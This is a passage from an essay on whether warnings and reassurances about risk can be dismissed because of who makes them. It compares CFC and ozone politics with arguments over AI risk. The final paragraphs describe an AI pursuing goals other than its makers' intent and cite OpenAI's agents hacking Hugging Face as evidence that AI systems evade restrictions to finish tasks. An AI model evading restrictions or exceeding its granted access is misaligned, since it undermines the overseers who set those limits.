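Some sceptics offered an elite-engineered explanation, claiming that chemical companies had invented the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer to sell substitutes for products whose patents were expiring, and had paid environmental groups to spread it. DuPont did come to see a profit in regulation. It supported international limits in 1986, when CFCs were earning it little and it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between environmentalists and industry "the green and the greedy". But DuPont had resisted regulation for most of the previous decade, so it can hardly have invented the theory. Its hope of profit helps explain why it changed sides, but is not evidence about the chemistry.

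The second premise of the debunking argument is false here. Molina and Rowland gave their warning because of a calculation, and if CFCs had been harmless, they would have had nothing to announce. People who gave up hairspray in 1975 could not check the calculation, but they were right to take it seriously.

The ozone case was chosen because the warning proved correct, so it cannot show how often such warnings are correct. Sincere campaigners also publicised the figure of 1.5 million missing children, which was badly wrong. A fair estimate would need a list of past alarms chosen without regard to whether they proved correct. Scientists could also measure ozone while there was still time to act, and they may not be able to measure the danger from AI as clearly.

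### Reassurance has an origin too

DuPont's reassurances deserved at least as much suspicion as the warnings. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, cites a 1975 report in a trade magazine that DuPont's chairman had called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". DuPont earned money from CFCs, so it had a reason to say this whether or not CFCs were harmful. Anyone who felt safe only because of such statements therefore had no good reason to feel safe.

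The same argument applies to optimism about AI. Investors and companies that would lose money from strict rules have a reason to call the danger imaginary even if it is real, and some of them are spending heavily on elections. GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* suggests that people might exploit uncertainty about superintelligence the way the tobacco industry exploited uncertainty about cancer. The institute studies global catastrophes, so it has a stake in the subject too.

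If both the warnings and the reassurances come from people who would have said the same thing however large the risk was, we should ignore both and use the estimate we would have made without them. That estimate need not be low. Calm also needs explaining, though critics of alarm sometimes treat it as the natural state. Garland points out that Cohen also studied denial, the failure to react to something that deserves a reaction. He adds that sociologists have no category for a reaction that is about right, although they need some idea of what such a reaction would be before they can call anything a panic or a denial.

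People also look for bias mainly in their opponents. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it did. Ballantyne also reviews other research in which people see much more bias in others than in themselves. We should therefore expect critics of AI alarm to notice the donors, and campaigners to notice the investors, even if both sides are equally biased.

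A better test is to examine the reasons that someone with an obvious interest gives for a claim. *Why They Disagree* (2025) does this for Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs the campaign against strict AI rules. Andreessen objects that the case for existential risk contradicts itself, because it requires a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. This objection is weak because a machine could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue a different goal, just as a clever employee can understand the company's aims and embezzle its money.

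His other main objection, that nobody can test the theory, is stronger, since researchers can't run an experiment on human extinction. But they can test some of the steps in the argument, such as whether AI systems evade restrictions to complete a task. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence that they do, though it falls far short of showing that AI could destroy humanity.
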